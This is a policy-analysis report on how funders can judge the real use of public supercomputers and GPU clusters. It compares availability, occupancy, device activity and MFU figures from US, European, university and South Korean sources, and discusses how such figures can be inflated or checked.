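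Official evaluations still rely on the TOP500 list. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) quotes a supporting study that called EuroHPC's machines "very successful" because they appeared on the list, and took this as a sign of global competitiveness. A listing is reasonable evidence that Europe bought large machines, but a funder needs uptime records to know how they have run since.

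### Scheduled and overall availability

The DOE's centres publish two kinds of availability. Let *T* be the number of hours in the period, *P* the hours of planned outage and *U* the hours of unplanned outage. Then

overall availability = (*T* − *P* − *U*) / *T*

scheduled availability = (*T* − *P* − *U*) / (*T* − *P*).

Overall availability is the share of all hours in which users could reach the machine. Scheduled availability excludes planned maintenance from the total, so it shows how much of the promised time the operator delivered.

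If the operator closes the machine for 24 hours of planned maintenance in a 30-day month (720 hours), and a cooling fault stops it for another 12, users have it for 684 hours. Overall availability is then 684/720, or 95.0 per cent. Scheduled availability, which leaves planned maintenance out of the total hours, is 684/696, or 98.3 per cent.

If the engineers had foreseen the cooling fault and warned users a day ahead, the 12 hours would have counted as planned and scheduled availability would have risen to 684/684, or 100 per cent, even though users would have lost the same amount of time. The definition therefore needs rules on how much notice users must get, and the DOE's centres have them. An emergency repair counts as planned only if users get at least 24 hours' notice, and regular maintenance only if they get at least 72. If maintenance overruns by more than four hours, the overrun counts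 as an unplanned outage. A funder whose contract lacks such rules should look at overall availability first.

Both formulas measure time but don't specify how much of the machine must be working for that time to count. If 28 of 560 nodes are broken all month, an operator that counts node-hours would report 95 per cent availability, while one that calls the machine available whenever users can log in would report 100 per cent. Argonne avoided this problem in the Polaris acceptance test by adding up each node's hours separately.

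### The American assessments

Each year the DOE asks its two "leadership" centres, at Argonne and Oak Ridge, a fixed set of questions, including whether the facility met its operating targets and whether projects used too little or too much of their time. The centres publish their answers. The 2024 figures for Frontier and Summit come from *2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025), and those for Polaris come from ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report*. Targets are in brackets.

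| Machine | Scheduled availability | Overall availability | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 99.81% (90%) | 98.49% (85%) | 86.66% (no target) |
| Summit, 24 January to 15 November | 98.92% (95%) | 98.53% (90%) | 73.34% (no target) |
| Polaris | 99.6% (90%) | 97.7% (90%) | 94.7% (no target) |

All three machines easily beat their targets, which are low. Oak Ridge's target for overall availability rises from 80 per cent in a machine's first year to 85 in the second and 90 from the third, because new machines break down more. Frontier's target for 2024 allowed 55 days of outages, and the machine had about five and a half. A statement that a machine met such a target is weak evidence, and a funder learns far more from the actual availability figure.

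The reports also give average times between outages, which allow a rough check of the figures' consistency. Oak Ridge calculates the mean time to failure as the hours in the year, less unplanned outages, divided by the number of unplanned outages plus one. For Frontier this was 2,192 hours, which fits three unplanned outages totalling about 16 hours. The availability figures separately imply 16 or 17 hours. The average time between outages of any kind was 665 hours, which fits twelve outages in the year. The three separately published figures are therefore consistent, as expected if the centre calculated them from the same records.

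The Polaris figures are less consistent. They imply two unplanned outages of the whole system, totalling about six hours, but scheduled availability of 99.6 per cent implies a loss of more than 30 hours. This is probably because ALCF also counts node-hours lost when only part of the machine is down.

In these reports, utilisation is the share of available node-hours that jobs occupied, so downtime does not lower it. Jobs occupied 86.66 per cent of Frontier's available node-hours, or about 85 per cent of all node-hours in the year. The centres also count jobs run by their own staff and by suppliers. Frontier's three main research programmes used 69.0 million of the 83.6 million node-hours available, or 82.5 per cent. None of these percentages measures how intensively jobs used the GPUs they occupied.

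The choice of total also matters for Polaris. Its three research programmes used 4.20 million node-hours in 2024. All 560 nodes could have supplied about 4.81 million in the hours the machine was available, so the programmes used 87 per cent of that capacity. The published figure of 94.7 per cent must either include other jobs or use a smaller total. A smaller total is plausible, because the centre bought 56 of the nodes for urgent, on-demand work and has to keep them fairly free.

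Neither centre has a target for utilisation, although ALCF notes that 80 per cent or more is generally acceptable for a machine of this kind. Oak Ridge does have a target for large jobs, which required at least 35 per cent of the node-hours used on Frontier to go to jobs that took up a fifth of the machine or more. In 2024 the share was 57.55 per cent. This figure is useful to a funder that paid extra to have thousands of GPUs in one place, because small jobs could run on cheaper clusters. It also covers a year of users' work, whereas a TOP500 score covers one run by the staff.

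These annual assessments are the most informative operators' reports in this field, but they are published late. In July 2026, the newest assessment listed in OLCF's *Center Reports* was still the one for 2024. Hardware that ages within a few years may have lost a good part of its value before outsiders see the first full year of figures.

### EuroHPC and NAIRR

European hosts have to send EuroHPC JU much of the same information. But the EU and the host's country share the time on each machine, so a figure for node-hours may cover only the EU's share. If each had half the time, and EU projects used all of theirs while national projects used half of theirs, utilisation would be 100 per cent for the EU's share but 75 per cent for the whole machine. Availability figures can be compared with Frontier's only if the host says whether planned maintenance counts as downtime.

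The American programme closest to the public AI schemes in Britain and South Korea is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that gives researchers time on other organisations' machines. Its use is hard to trace in the operators' assessments. Oak Ridge kept Summit running for an extra year partly to supply NAIRR, but the table that divides Summit's hours among allocation programmes has no line for it. ALCF reports that its experimental AI machines supported three of the pilot's first projects, but not how many hours those projects used. Calculating how much computing NAIRR delivered would require a separate figure from every contributor, in units that can be added together.

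### Requests as a measure of demand

Operators and ministries often use the oversubscription ratio to show that a machine is needed. This ratio is the number of hours applicants requested divided by the number available.

Australia's national scheme for sharing out supercomputer time reached about that level in its round for 2026. Garland, in *While AI Data Centres Boom, Public Research Hits a Wall*, relays figures from the two centres that run the machines. They received 245 applications for more than 2.2 billion compute hours, nearly three times the supply. The success rate fell from the usual 70 to 80 per cent to the mid-40s. (The scheme serves all of science, and its compute hours are not GPU-hours.)

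On these figures, the average applicant asked for about 9 million hours. If the scheme gave out its whole supply of roughly 750 million hours to about 110 successful projects, each received nearly 7 million on average. The centres therefore seem to have dealt with the shortage mostly by turning projects away and partly by trimming awards. Garland also observes that successful groups tended to get larger allocations than before.

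The ratio is evidence of real demand, because writing an application takes work and few people do it for a machine they don't want. But applicants lose nothing by requesting extra hours. Researchers who expect cuts have a reason to ask for more than they need, and that incentive grows with competition. If every applicant doubles their request, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 3 with no change in the computing they need.

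On Polaris in 2024, smaller projects used 0.97 million of the 2.86 million node-hours that ALCF's director gave them, about a third. ALCF's explanation is that most of these projects were exploratory. If applicants everywhere used only a third of what they asked for, requests for three times a machine's capacity would only just fill it. But larger projects, in the DOE's main competitive programme, used 2.63 million node-hours on Polaris, slightly more than the 2.5 million originally awarded, after ALCF gave some of them extra time. Australia's applicants are probably more like these larger projects, so the shortage there is likely to be real, though its size is uncertain.

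Operators plan for unused time by allocating more time than their machines can supply. ALCF allocated 6.66 million node-hours on Polaris for 2024, but the machine could have supplied only 4.92 million even with no outages. Some of the allocated time belonged to projects that continued into 2025, but the excess also helps to keep the machine busy when projects start late or stall. Oak Ridge gave the same reason for over-allocating Summit in its last year. Allocations above 100 per cent of capacity therefore do not show that a machine is fully used.

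Requests can also understate demand because they leave out researchers who never heard of the scheme, missed its annual deadline or thought their chances too poor to apply. After a round with a success rate in the mid-40s percent, some Australian groups may not apply next time, and the ratio would then fall even though the need stayed the same.

### Who checks the reports

In the United States the first check comes from the funder, the DOE, which agrees targets with each centre, asks the questions and reviews the answers. ALCF's assessment includes a response to a recommendation from the previous year's review. Oak Ridge also has weekly calls with the department's programme office and sends it monthly and quarterly reports. An official who follows a machine this closely would probably notice a long outage that the annual figures left out. Smaller errors do get through, however, and Abraham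 and colleagues give Summit's scheduled availability as 98.82 per cent in their summary but 98.92 per cent in the chapter on operations.

The data still come from the operator. During the Polaris acceptance test, ALCF's software queried the scheduler for the state of every node once a minute and took the start and end of each job from the scheduler's logs. A reviewer who receives only the resulting percentage can check whether it is plausible, but not whether the software missed a fault or counted a broken node as healthy. Checking for those errors requires the logs, which auditors can demand but most funders never request.

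User surveys are another check on reported availability, since users notice when they can't work. In Oak Ridge's survey for 2024, 90 per cent of Summit's users were satisfied with how rarely it went down, which fits the reported figure. But the centre runs the survey itself, and people who gave up on a machine are less likely to respond.

Some operators publish the underlying records. ALCF (2025) offers a public file of Aurora's machine status from 27 January to 30 April 2025. The file is smaller than two kilobytes, so it could hold a short list of outages but not the history of more than ten thousand nodes. ALCF's feature on Aurora's first year describes the research done on the machine but gives no figure for availability or utilisation.

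## Machine logs and the measurement of utilisation

Operators calculate their usage figures from machine records. The scheduler's log records which job held which GPUs and for how long, and counters on each GPU record what the chip was doing during that time. Most published figures come from the scheduler's log, which shared clusters already keep to divide time among projects. The counters usually give a much lower number. The gap matters to a funder because a GPU costs the same to buy whether the program holding it is training a model or has stalled.

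### What the scheduler and the GPUs record

When a user submits a job, the scheduler records the account, the project, the number of GPUs requested and the time limit. It later adds the start time, the end time, the nodes it assigned and whether the job finished, failed or ran out of time. The start and end times give the GPU-hours the job held, counted from when the scheduler assigned the GPUs.

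A GPU's hardware counters are small circuits that count events on the chip, such as the cycles in which a particular unit was working. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads them once a second by default and up to ten times a second, according to *Profiling*, a part of its documentation. The counters measure how many of the chip's computing units are active, how busy its matrix-multiplication circuits (tensor cores) are, and how much data moves to and from memory. Nvidia's tools also record the power each GPU draws.

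A counter reading includes a time and a node but no job number, so someone has to match it to the scheduler's log to find the job. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) did this for Perlmutter, a national supercomputer in California, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*. If the log shows a job running on a node at 14:05, any reading from that node at 14:05 belongs to that job. The method is simple but involves large files. In *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs*, Cornelius, Cross and colleagues (2025) used a year of readings from Argonne's Polaris, taken every five seconds, which came to 3.2 billion rows and 800 gigabytes.

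The XDMoD software combines the records of many machines at computing centres that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports. According to *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018), it collects job and performance data from each machine and breaks down use by field of science, institution, project leader or job size. A funder with such a system can compare its machines without waiting for each operator's annual report.

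### Occupancy, device activity and model FLOPs utilisation

Let *A* be the GPU-hours available in a period, *H* the GPU-hours held by users' jobs, and *B* the GPU-hours in which the counters show the GPUs computing. Then

occupancy = *H* / *A*

device activity = *B* / *A*.

Some studies instead divide *B* by *H*, which measures the activity of only the GPUs that jobs held. The result is always at least as high as when unallocated GPUs are included.

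Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) applies only to AI models. (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps.) It compares the arithmetic that a training run needed with the most the hardware could have done in the same time. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives the usual formula:

MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations needed per token) / peak operations per second.

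*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that needs 57.9 billion operations per token (a word or part of a word), on GPUs with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A GPU would have to process about 43,000 tokens a second to reach 100 per cent model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). At 15,000 tokens a second, its MFU would be 35 per cent.

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) compares the speed a GPU achieves with its peak speed, which is higher for less precise numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* used 4-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic but divided by the peak for 16-bit numbers, and it notes that MFU calculated this way can exceed 100 per cent. An MFU figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the source states which peak it used.

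### Why "GPU utilisation" can read 100 per cent

The figure that most people call GPU utilisation comes from nvidia-smi, a standard tool for inspecting Nvidia's GPUs. It is the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. An Nvidia A100 has 108 computing units, called streaming multiprocessors. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job using just one of them can register as 100 per cent utilisation, although more than 99 per cent of the units are idle.

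A better counter, SM activity, averages over all the units. The reading is 20 per cent whether a program uses a fifth of the units all the time or all of them a fifth of the time. According to NVIDIA, a reading of at least 80 per cent is necessary but not sufficient for effective use, and a reading below 50 per cent probably indicates ineffective use.

SM activity can overstate how much work a job is doing, because an SM waiting for data from memory counts as active. For AI work, tensor activity is a stricter measure, since it counts only cycles in which the matrix circuits were working. Nvidia also has a counter called "SM occupancy", which measures how many groups of threads are loaded on each SM. It does not measure whether a GPU has been allocated to a job, so a funder that asks for "occupancy" should define the word.

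The counters need checking. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, slides from a German university, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) report that SM utilisation sometimes exceeded GPU utilisation in their tests, though they had expected it never would.

### One month on a 1,000-GPU cluster

In an invented example, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could supply 720,000 GPU-hours over 30 days. Maintenance and faults close the whole cluster for 36 hours, which leaves 684,000. Users' jobs are allocated 615,600 of those. For about a third of that time the jobs are loading data, waiting for a person or running on CPUs, so the GPUs run programs for only 410,400 GPU-hours. Those programs keep about 58 per cent of the GPUs' processing units busy on average, equivalent to 239,400 hours of fully active GPUs.

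| What the operator counts | GPU-hours | Share of all hours | Share of available hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours in the month | 720,000 | 100% | – |
| Available to users | 684,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Held by jobs (occupancy) | 615,600 | 86% | 90% |
| Running at least one program (device activity, from nvidia-smi) | 410,400 | 57% | 60% |
| Weighted by the share of units active (device activity, from SM activity) | 239,400 | 33% | 35% |

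The operator can report that the cluster was 90 per cent used, while an engineer would get 60 per cent by averaging the nvidia-smi readings and 35 per cent by averaging SM activity. All three figures are shares of the same 684,000 hours. If the engineer counted only the hours that jobs held, the nvidia-smi average would be 67 per cent.

MFU would be lower still. If every job in the month were a training run with an MFU of 20 per cent, the cluster would perform 18 per cent of the arithmetic it theoretically could in the hours it was available (0.9 × 0.2).

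Utilisation therefore needs quite a detailed definition before two operators' figures can be compared. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) proposes defining it for university clusters as the share of available GPU-hours in active use over the past seven days, sampled every minute. A node counts as idle if its GPU utilisation stays below 5 per cent for half an hour. This definition still uses the lenient kind of reading, but it specifies the period, the denominator and the idle threshold, which the published figure for South Korea's GPUs does not.

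### Logs from national and university machines

Polaris allows the most direct comparison, because its operator and a group of researchers both published figures for 2024. The operator reported 94.7 per cent utilisation, meaning the share of the machine that was occupied by jobs. Cornelius and colleagues joined the scheduler's log to the GPU counters for the same year and found that in about 75 per cent of jobs, the GPUs were active for half the running time or less. This was on a lenient measure, which counts a GPU as active whenever any program is running on it.

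That result counts every job equally whatever its size, so it isn't an average for the machine. A few large jobs could have been busy even if many small ones were idle. The power readings make this less likely. The four GPUs in a node draw about 200 watts when idle and can draw 1,600. Jobs typically drew about 400 watts, and Cornelius and colleagues found the same pattern in small, medium and large jobs. On average, jobs used about a seventh of the range between idle and full power.

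Cankur and colleagues analysed 75,703 Perlmutter jobs from March 2025, using readings taken every ten seconds. Average GPU utilisation was highest, at 47 to 48 per cent, for jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs. For jobs on more than 512 GPUs, the median fell to about 20 per cent, which they think was probably because GPUs were waiting for one another. These figures are on the high side because the researchers removed every job with average utilisation below 1 per cent, which would exclude a GPU that someone reserved and forgot. They also removed jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs run by staff.

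Perlmutter's scheduler always assigns whole nodes of four GPUs. In 12 per cent of the four-GPU jobs, around 7,700 in one month, three of the GPUs were never used. The scheduler's log recorded four GPU-hours for every one these jobs needed, so high occupancy can be partly a result of the allocation rule.

Reported utilisation also depends on whether the figure is an average or a maximum. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) covers Perlmutter in the same month, but only jobs running VASP, a program for simulating materials. At least 90 per cent of these jobs reached a maximum GPU utilisation above 82 per cent. VASP may well use GPUs better than the average program, but a job also needs only one busy moment to record a high maximum. An operator could therefore truthfully report "peak utilisation" above 80 per cent for a machine whose GPUs were active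 less than half the time.

Princeton University's cluster is much smaller, with 319 GPUs. Sheinberg and colleagues recorded SM activity ten times a second during ten days in autumn 2024, when 150 users ran 7,399 jobs. SM activity averaged 29 per cent across the cluster, and half the jobs averaged below 5 per cent. Completely idle jobs accounted for 2.8 per cent of the reserved GPU time, so forgotten reservations explained little of the low utilisation. Most of the unused capacity came from programs that used a small part of the chip or used it in bursts.

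*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent measurements, taken from 756 GPUs at a university over 31 days in February and March 2026. It covers jobs of two hours or longer, to exclude most debugging. GPUs were active for 61 per cent of the time they were allocated to these jobs. For 15 per cent of the time a program was loaded but did almost nothing, and for the remaining 24 per cent no program was loaded. A GPU counted as active if any of several counters reached only 5 per cent, or if there was a modest flow of data between chips, so the 61 per cent includes light use.

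Newly installed hardware can show lower utilisation for a time. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that on Delta, an academic machine in Illinois, average GPU utilisation was around 51 per cent for A100s but 20 per cent for H100s, which were still in an early stage of deployment. Some H100s had no jobs at all. A funder that measures a cluster in its first few months should expect similarly low utilisation, and a second measurement six months later would be more informative.

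These studies all found that GPUs assigned to jobs are often inactive or lightly loaded, but they used different counters, totals and filters, so they don't give a single figure for public machines. A funder that has only an occupancy figure should assume device activity is well below it, possibly by half or more.

Some jobs hold GPUs without ever starting. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) analysed 40 million records that Alibaba had released from its own clusters. In 52.7 per cent of them, the job was assigned to a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. This is a share of records, not GPU-hours, so the share of time lost could be quite different. The figure may also differ between a commercial cloud and a national laboratory, but a scheduler's log at either would count those GPUs as occupied.

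### Published figures for large training runs

Companies and research groups that train large language models usually publish MFU, so their figures look low compared with a typical occupancy rate. The table gives some recent MFU figures.

| Training run or group of runs | MFU | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 38–43% | Training on H100s |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | about 31% | Estimate from the published speed |
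| EngGPT2 | 21% | Average of the main training phase; peak of 31% |
| Beam | 21% | Steady running; 18% including slow periods after restarts |
| Mecellem (MareNostrum 5, Spain) | 19–21% | Medians, without pauses for saving and testing |
| Nvidia's internal clusters | about 20% | Two-week average |

The Llama figure comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), which quotes Meta's range. The figures for the next two models in the table with published averages come from *EngGPT2* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes Turkish legal models trained on a public European supercomputer in Barcelona.

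Apertus is a Swiss language model trained on the public supercomputer Alps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of about 723 tokens a second per GPU for the 70-billion-parameter version. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so each GPU did about 3.0 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If its peak was the same as an H100's, 9.89 × 10¹⁴, the MFU was about 31 per cent. This estimate is for well-tuned running. Early runs were slower and restarted often because of slow storage and faults in drivers and network software. Training the largest model took over 6 million GPU-hours in total.

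An MFU of 40 per cent is a good result, whereas an occupancy of 40 per cent means that nobody was using most of the cluster. During an efficient training run, the ordinary GPU utilisation reading may be close to 100 per cent while MFU is 40, because the chips also spend time moving data and waiting for results from other chips. The 29 per cent at Princeton is SM activity averaged over a whole cluster, including GPUs that no job held, so it is not directly comparable with Llama's MFU of 38 to 43 per cent. MFU also depends on the type of training. Beam's fell to 7.7 per cent when the model was learning to handle very long texts.

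The Barcelona runs had about the same MFU as the average at Nvidia, which makes the chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia regards 35 to 50 per cent as healthy but that its own clusters averaged about 20 per cent. Low MFU on a public machine is therefore not good evidence that a public operator is worse than a private one.

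The Nvidia engineers also found that MFU figures can be badly wrong. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54 per cent, which made it look like one of the best in the company, but the counters indicated only 26 per cent. The training software had overestimated how much arithmetic the model needed by a factor of about three, and the corrected MFU was 18 per cent. The error seems to have been unintentional, but it would have misled a funder that saw only the first figure.

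Their alternative uses the counters alone:

estimated MFU = tensor activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed).

An operator can calculate this estimate for every job without having information about the model or asking users to change their programs. Across 608 training jobs, the estimate averaged 25.0 per cent and the reported model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) averaged 25.1 per cent, but for individual jobs the two figures differed by an average of 6 percentage points. The estimate is therefore better suited to monitoring a whole cluster than to judging a single project.

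### The 5 per cent figure from company clusters

A much lower figure circulated in April 2026, when *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) reported an average GPU utilisation of 5 per cent across 23,000 company clusters. (Kubernetes is software that runs and manages programs across many servers.) Cast AI sells software for optimising such clusters, so it benefits if companies believe they waste most of their capacity. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* adds that the measurements were taken before any optimisation, and that one organisation reached 49 per cent on its H200s.

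The 5 per cent figure may still be an accurate average for those clusters. Companies often keep GPUs ready for sudden demand from customers, and a small firm may rent one GPU and use it for an hour a day. Neither is much like a national research cluster with a queue. An academic review that Zhang and Liao cite gives a range of 25 to 50 per cent for clusters at large companies such as Alibaba and Microsoft, which is closer to the academic measurements above. Five per cent would be the wrong comparison for a public programme, whether critics quoted it as a normal rate or a ministry quoted it to make 30 per cent look good.

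### Why 100 per cent is the wrong target

A full cluster makes people wait. The simplest model of a queue has one machine, with jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If the machine is busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, then

average wait = average job length × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

With one-hour jobs, the average wait is one hour at 50 per cent occupancy, four hours at 80 per cent, nine at 90 and nineteen at 95. Waits are much shorter at the same occupancy in a cluster with hundreds of GPUs, because a small job can take whichever GPU comes free first, but they also rise steeply as occupancy approaches 100 per cent.

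Large jobs wait longest on a crowded cluster because they need many GPUs at once. At Princeton the median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that this may be why users requested a single GPU for 95 per cent of jobs. If so, crowding discourages users from submitting the large jobs that justify building a cluster.

To start a large job, the scheduler has to hold GPUs idle as earlier jobs finish. Suppose a job on the 1,000-GPU cluster needs 400 GPUs, and they become free at an even rate over 12 hours. Each is idle for six hours on average, so the cluster loses 2,400 GPU-hours before the job begins. Ten such jobs a month would waste 24,000 GPU-hours, or 3.3 per cent of the monthly total. The scheduler can fill part of the gap with short jobs, but only if it has reliable estimates of how long they will take. At Princeton,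 only about a fifth of users' requested times were within a factor of two of the actual running time.

Debugging and interactive work also leave gaps in GPU use. A researcher looking for an error may run a program for a minute, read the output for ten, and run it again. The researcher keeps the GPU between runs because giving it up would mean rejoining the queue. The GPU is idle for most of the session, but the debugging may prevent a large run from failing, which would waste far more GPU time.

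There seems to be no agreed best level of occupancy. Argonne regards 80 per cent or more as generally acceptable for a large research machine, and the queueing formula suggests why a funder shouldn't push for much above 90. A cluster for urgent or interactive work needs more spare capacity than one that runs week-long training jobs. It makes sense to set targets for occupancy and waiting times together, since an operator with only an occupancy target can meet it by letting the queue grow.

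Raising device activity, by contrast, doesn't have to lengthen the queue. Princeton's GPUs had an average SM activity of 29 per cent while users waited for days. The queue was evidence that jobs held most of the GPUs, but not that the jobs were using them heavily. Letting several small jobs share one GPU could increase activity and shorten the queue. Recent Nvidia GPUs can be split into as many as seven parts, though the parts have fixed sizes and won't suit every job. The cheapest response to a long queue may therefore be better scheduling, and a funder that receives a request for more GPUs should first ask for device activity data.

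### How far a funder can trust the logs

The operator controls both sets of records. Reading the detailed GPU counters requires administrator rights, according to NVIDIA, and an administrator can also pause the collection. There are good reasons to pause it, since some tools for tuning programs need the same circuits, but pausing leaves blanks in the log. If the operator averages only the available readings, blanks during idle periods will raise the average utilisation.

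A funder can check a log for missing data by comparing its row count with the number expected. Polaris has 560 nodes, and a reading from each every five seconds would have produced about 3.5 billion rows in 2024. Cornelius and colleagues had 3.2 billion, about 90 per cent of that. Outages explain only around two percentage points of the gap. The rest may have innocent causes, such as lost messages or rounding, but an operator should be able to account for the missing readings.

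An operator could also raise its utilisation figures by running jobs that do no useful work. A machine can be nearly full without any users, as Polaris was during its acceptance test. Nvidia's monitoring package includes a program that generates artificial load so that engineers can check the counters, and in Nvidia's example it pushes tensor activity to about 93 per cent. None of this is evidence that any public operator has faked its usage figures.

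Inflating occupancy with empty jobs would cost an operator little. Raising it from 70 to 90 per cent in the example month would take 136,800 GPU-hours of such jobs. If each GPU drew 400 watts, the maximum for an A100 on Polaris, they would use about 55,000 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost around €8,000 before cooling. Jobs that held GPUs without computing would cost even less, but they wouldn't raise device activity.

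Crudely faked utilisation is easy to spot if the funder has the detailed records. In Nvidia's example, the artificial load keeps the tensor cores busy but the memory-traffic reading is zero, whereas a real training run constantly moves data to and from memory. The scheduler's log also shows whose account ran each job. A funder can ask for occupancy figures that exclude jobs run by staff and suppliers, then look at the largest remaining accounts.

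A more careful operator could train a real model on worthless data. The counters would look normal, because they measure activity, not its purpose. Honest users also waste GPU time on unnecessary work. *ComputeWise* (2026) examined AI agents doing research tasks on GPUs and found that 22 per cent of the GPU time they held went to work that the answer didn't need, on top of 26 per cent that was idle. The tasks were chosen for their waste, so these shares aren't typical, but no counter would have separated the unneeded work from the rest. To find out whether the computing was useful, a funder has to ask the projects what they produced.

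Access to raw records is the most practical safeguard. With the scheduler's log and the counters, a funder can recalculate the operator's percentages, try them against a different total, and check a sample of jobs with the people who ran them. Such access is uncommon, however. Cankur and colleagues note as a limit of their study that comparable data are hard to get from other sites because of access rules and differences in monitoring. Users' privacy is also a concern, since a log can reveal what a company or research group is working on. Lei and colleagues removed information that could identify researchers and let users opt out. A funder could accept coded names, but opt-outs would leave gaps in its figures.

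Independent collection already exists on a small scale. Sheinberg and colleagues wrote their own program of a few hundred lines, and Princeton's administrators let them run it on the whole cluster for several months. The program used about 0.9 per cent of one processor core on a node with four GPUs. Such readings also need little storage. Lei and colleagues took readings every second, which compressed to between 20 and 100 megabytes per server per day, so a cluster with 250 servers would produce at most 25 gigabytes a day.

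A funder could require each operator to run a collector like this and send the readings straight to the funder's database. This would be particularly useful in South Korea, where the funder could match the readings to an inventory of the state's GPUs and leave out those that the companies keep for themselves. Sending the data immediately would make it harder to edit the history later. But the collector would still run on a machine that the operator administers, so a dishonest administrator could feed it false readings.

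Signed measurements would address that weakness, but for GPU use they are only an idea. The chip would contain a secret key that the operator can't read, and would use it to sign each set of numbered readings. If anyone changed a reading, the signature would no longer match, and a gap in the numbering would show that a set had been deleted. Some recent Nvidia GPUs can already sign a statement of their identity and built-in software, but that statement doesn't cover how busy they have been. A manufacturer would have to add the feature, and funders would have to trust the manufacturer. Even then, a signed log would confirm only that a particular chip was active at a particular time, not whether it was running a real workload or an empty job.

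Until then, a funder's best protection is to compare records that different people control. The scheduler's log, the GPU counters, the projects' own accounts of what they ran and the site's electricity use should roughly agree. An operator could easily fake one of them, but would have to alter several consistently to hide a cluster that stood idle for months.

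## Figures given to parliaments in South Korea and India

Outsiders rarely see a machine's logs, but a member of parliament can ask the ministry that pays for the machine how much it is used. South Korea's parliament holds an audit every October, for which its committees request documents from ministries and public agencies and question their officials. In 2026, members obtained utilization rates for two GPU schemes. India's government told parliament how many GPU-hours it had approved, which doesn't show how many were used, so evidence of use there comes mostly from the press and unnamed officials.

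### South Korea's rented GPUs

The South Korean government supplies both rented and purchased GPUs. Under its high-performance computing support programme, it rents GPUs from cloud companies and provides them mainly to industry. It rents partly because buying takes a long time. It has also bought roughly 10,000 GPUs, which it began distributing in February 2026. Digital Today reported that in March 2026 the science ministry invited cloud companies to supply the rental programme and, in a separate call, invited industry users to apply for more than 2,000 of the purchased GPUs.

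On 1 October 2026 Kim Woo-young, a member of the parliament's science committee, released figures from the ministry and its purchasing agency, NIPA, on the rented GPUs. The table shows the distribution reported in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026).

| Rate of use | GPUs in 2025 | GPUs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 443 (71.5%) | 350 (73.2%) |
| 50% to 80% | 141 (22.7%) | 84 (17.6%) |
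| 80% or more | 36 (5.8%) | 44 (9.2%) |
| Total allocated | 620 | 478 |

The lowest band could include both a GPU that nobody ever touched and one that was busy almost half the time, so the table says little about the average. If every GPU in 2025 had been at the bottom of its band, the average would have been

(443 × 0 + 141 × 50 + 36 × 80) / 620 ≈ 16 per cent.

If every GPU had been at the top of its band, the average would have been about 60 per cent. The limits for 2026 are almost the same. Using the middle of each band gives an average of 38 per cent for both years, but this assumes that the GPUs were spread evenly within the bands.

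The share of GPUs with utilisation below 50 per cent rose by less than two percentage points, or about eight of 478 GPUs, which is as many as one server holds. The figures for 2026 also cover nine months at most, and the share of heavily used GPUs rose. The figures are therefore not good evidence that use got worse.

According to the headline of the article by 남 and 한, 70 per cent of "government-supported GPUs" ran below 50 per cent. That figure covers only the 478 rented GPUs, about 4 per cent of the nearly 11,000 that the government had rented or bought for users by 2026, though readers could easily take it to cover all of the state's GPUs.

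### The GPUs that the state bought

Two weeks later, Choi Hyung-doo, who had also obtained the delivery figures through questions, released usage rates for the purchased GPUs. Average monthly use reportedly rose from 26.8 per cent in March to 51.5 per cent in September.

The users changed during those months. In February the ministry gave GPUs to companies, universities and research institutes, in April to national projects, and in August to teams building South Korean foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). Digital Today put the three allocations at about 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000 GPUs.

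The meaning of the March figure therefore depends on which GPUs the ministry counted. It probably counted only those it had handed out, in which case users ran them about a quarter of the time and the rise between March and September was real. If it counted all 10,456 of the state's GPUs, the equivalent of about 2,800 were in use. The call for the February round had offered 4,336 GPUs, according to Asia Business Daily, so the rate for those would have been about 65 per cent, and use per allocated GPU would have fallen by September. This seems unlikely because the ministry also told Choi that skilled users reach 50 to 60 per cent, and a mixed group of users would have had to exceed that in the scheme's second month.

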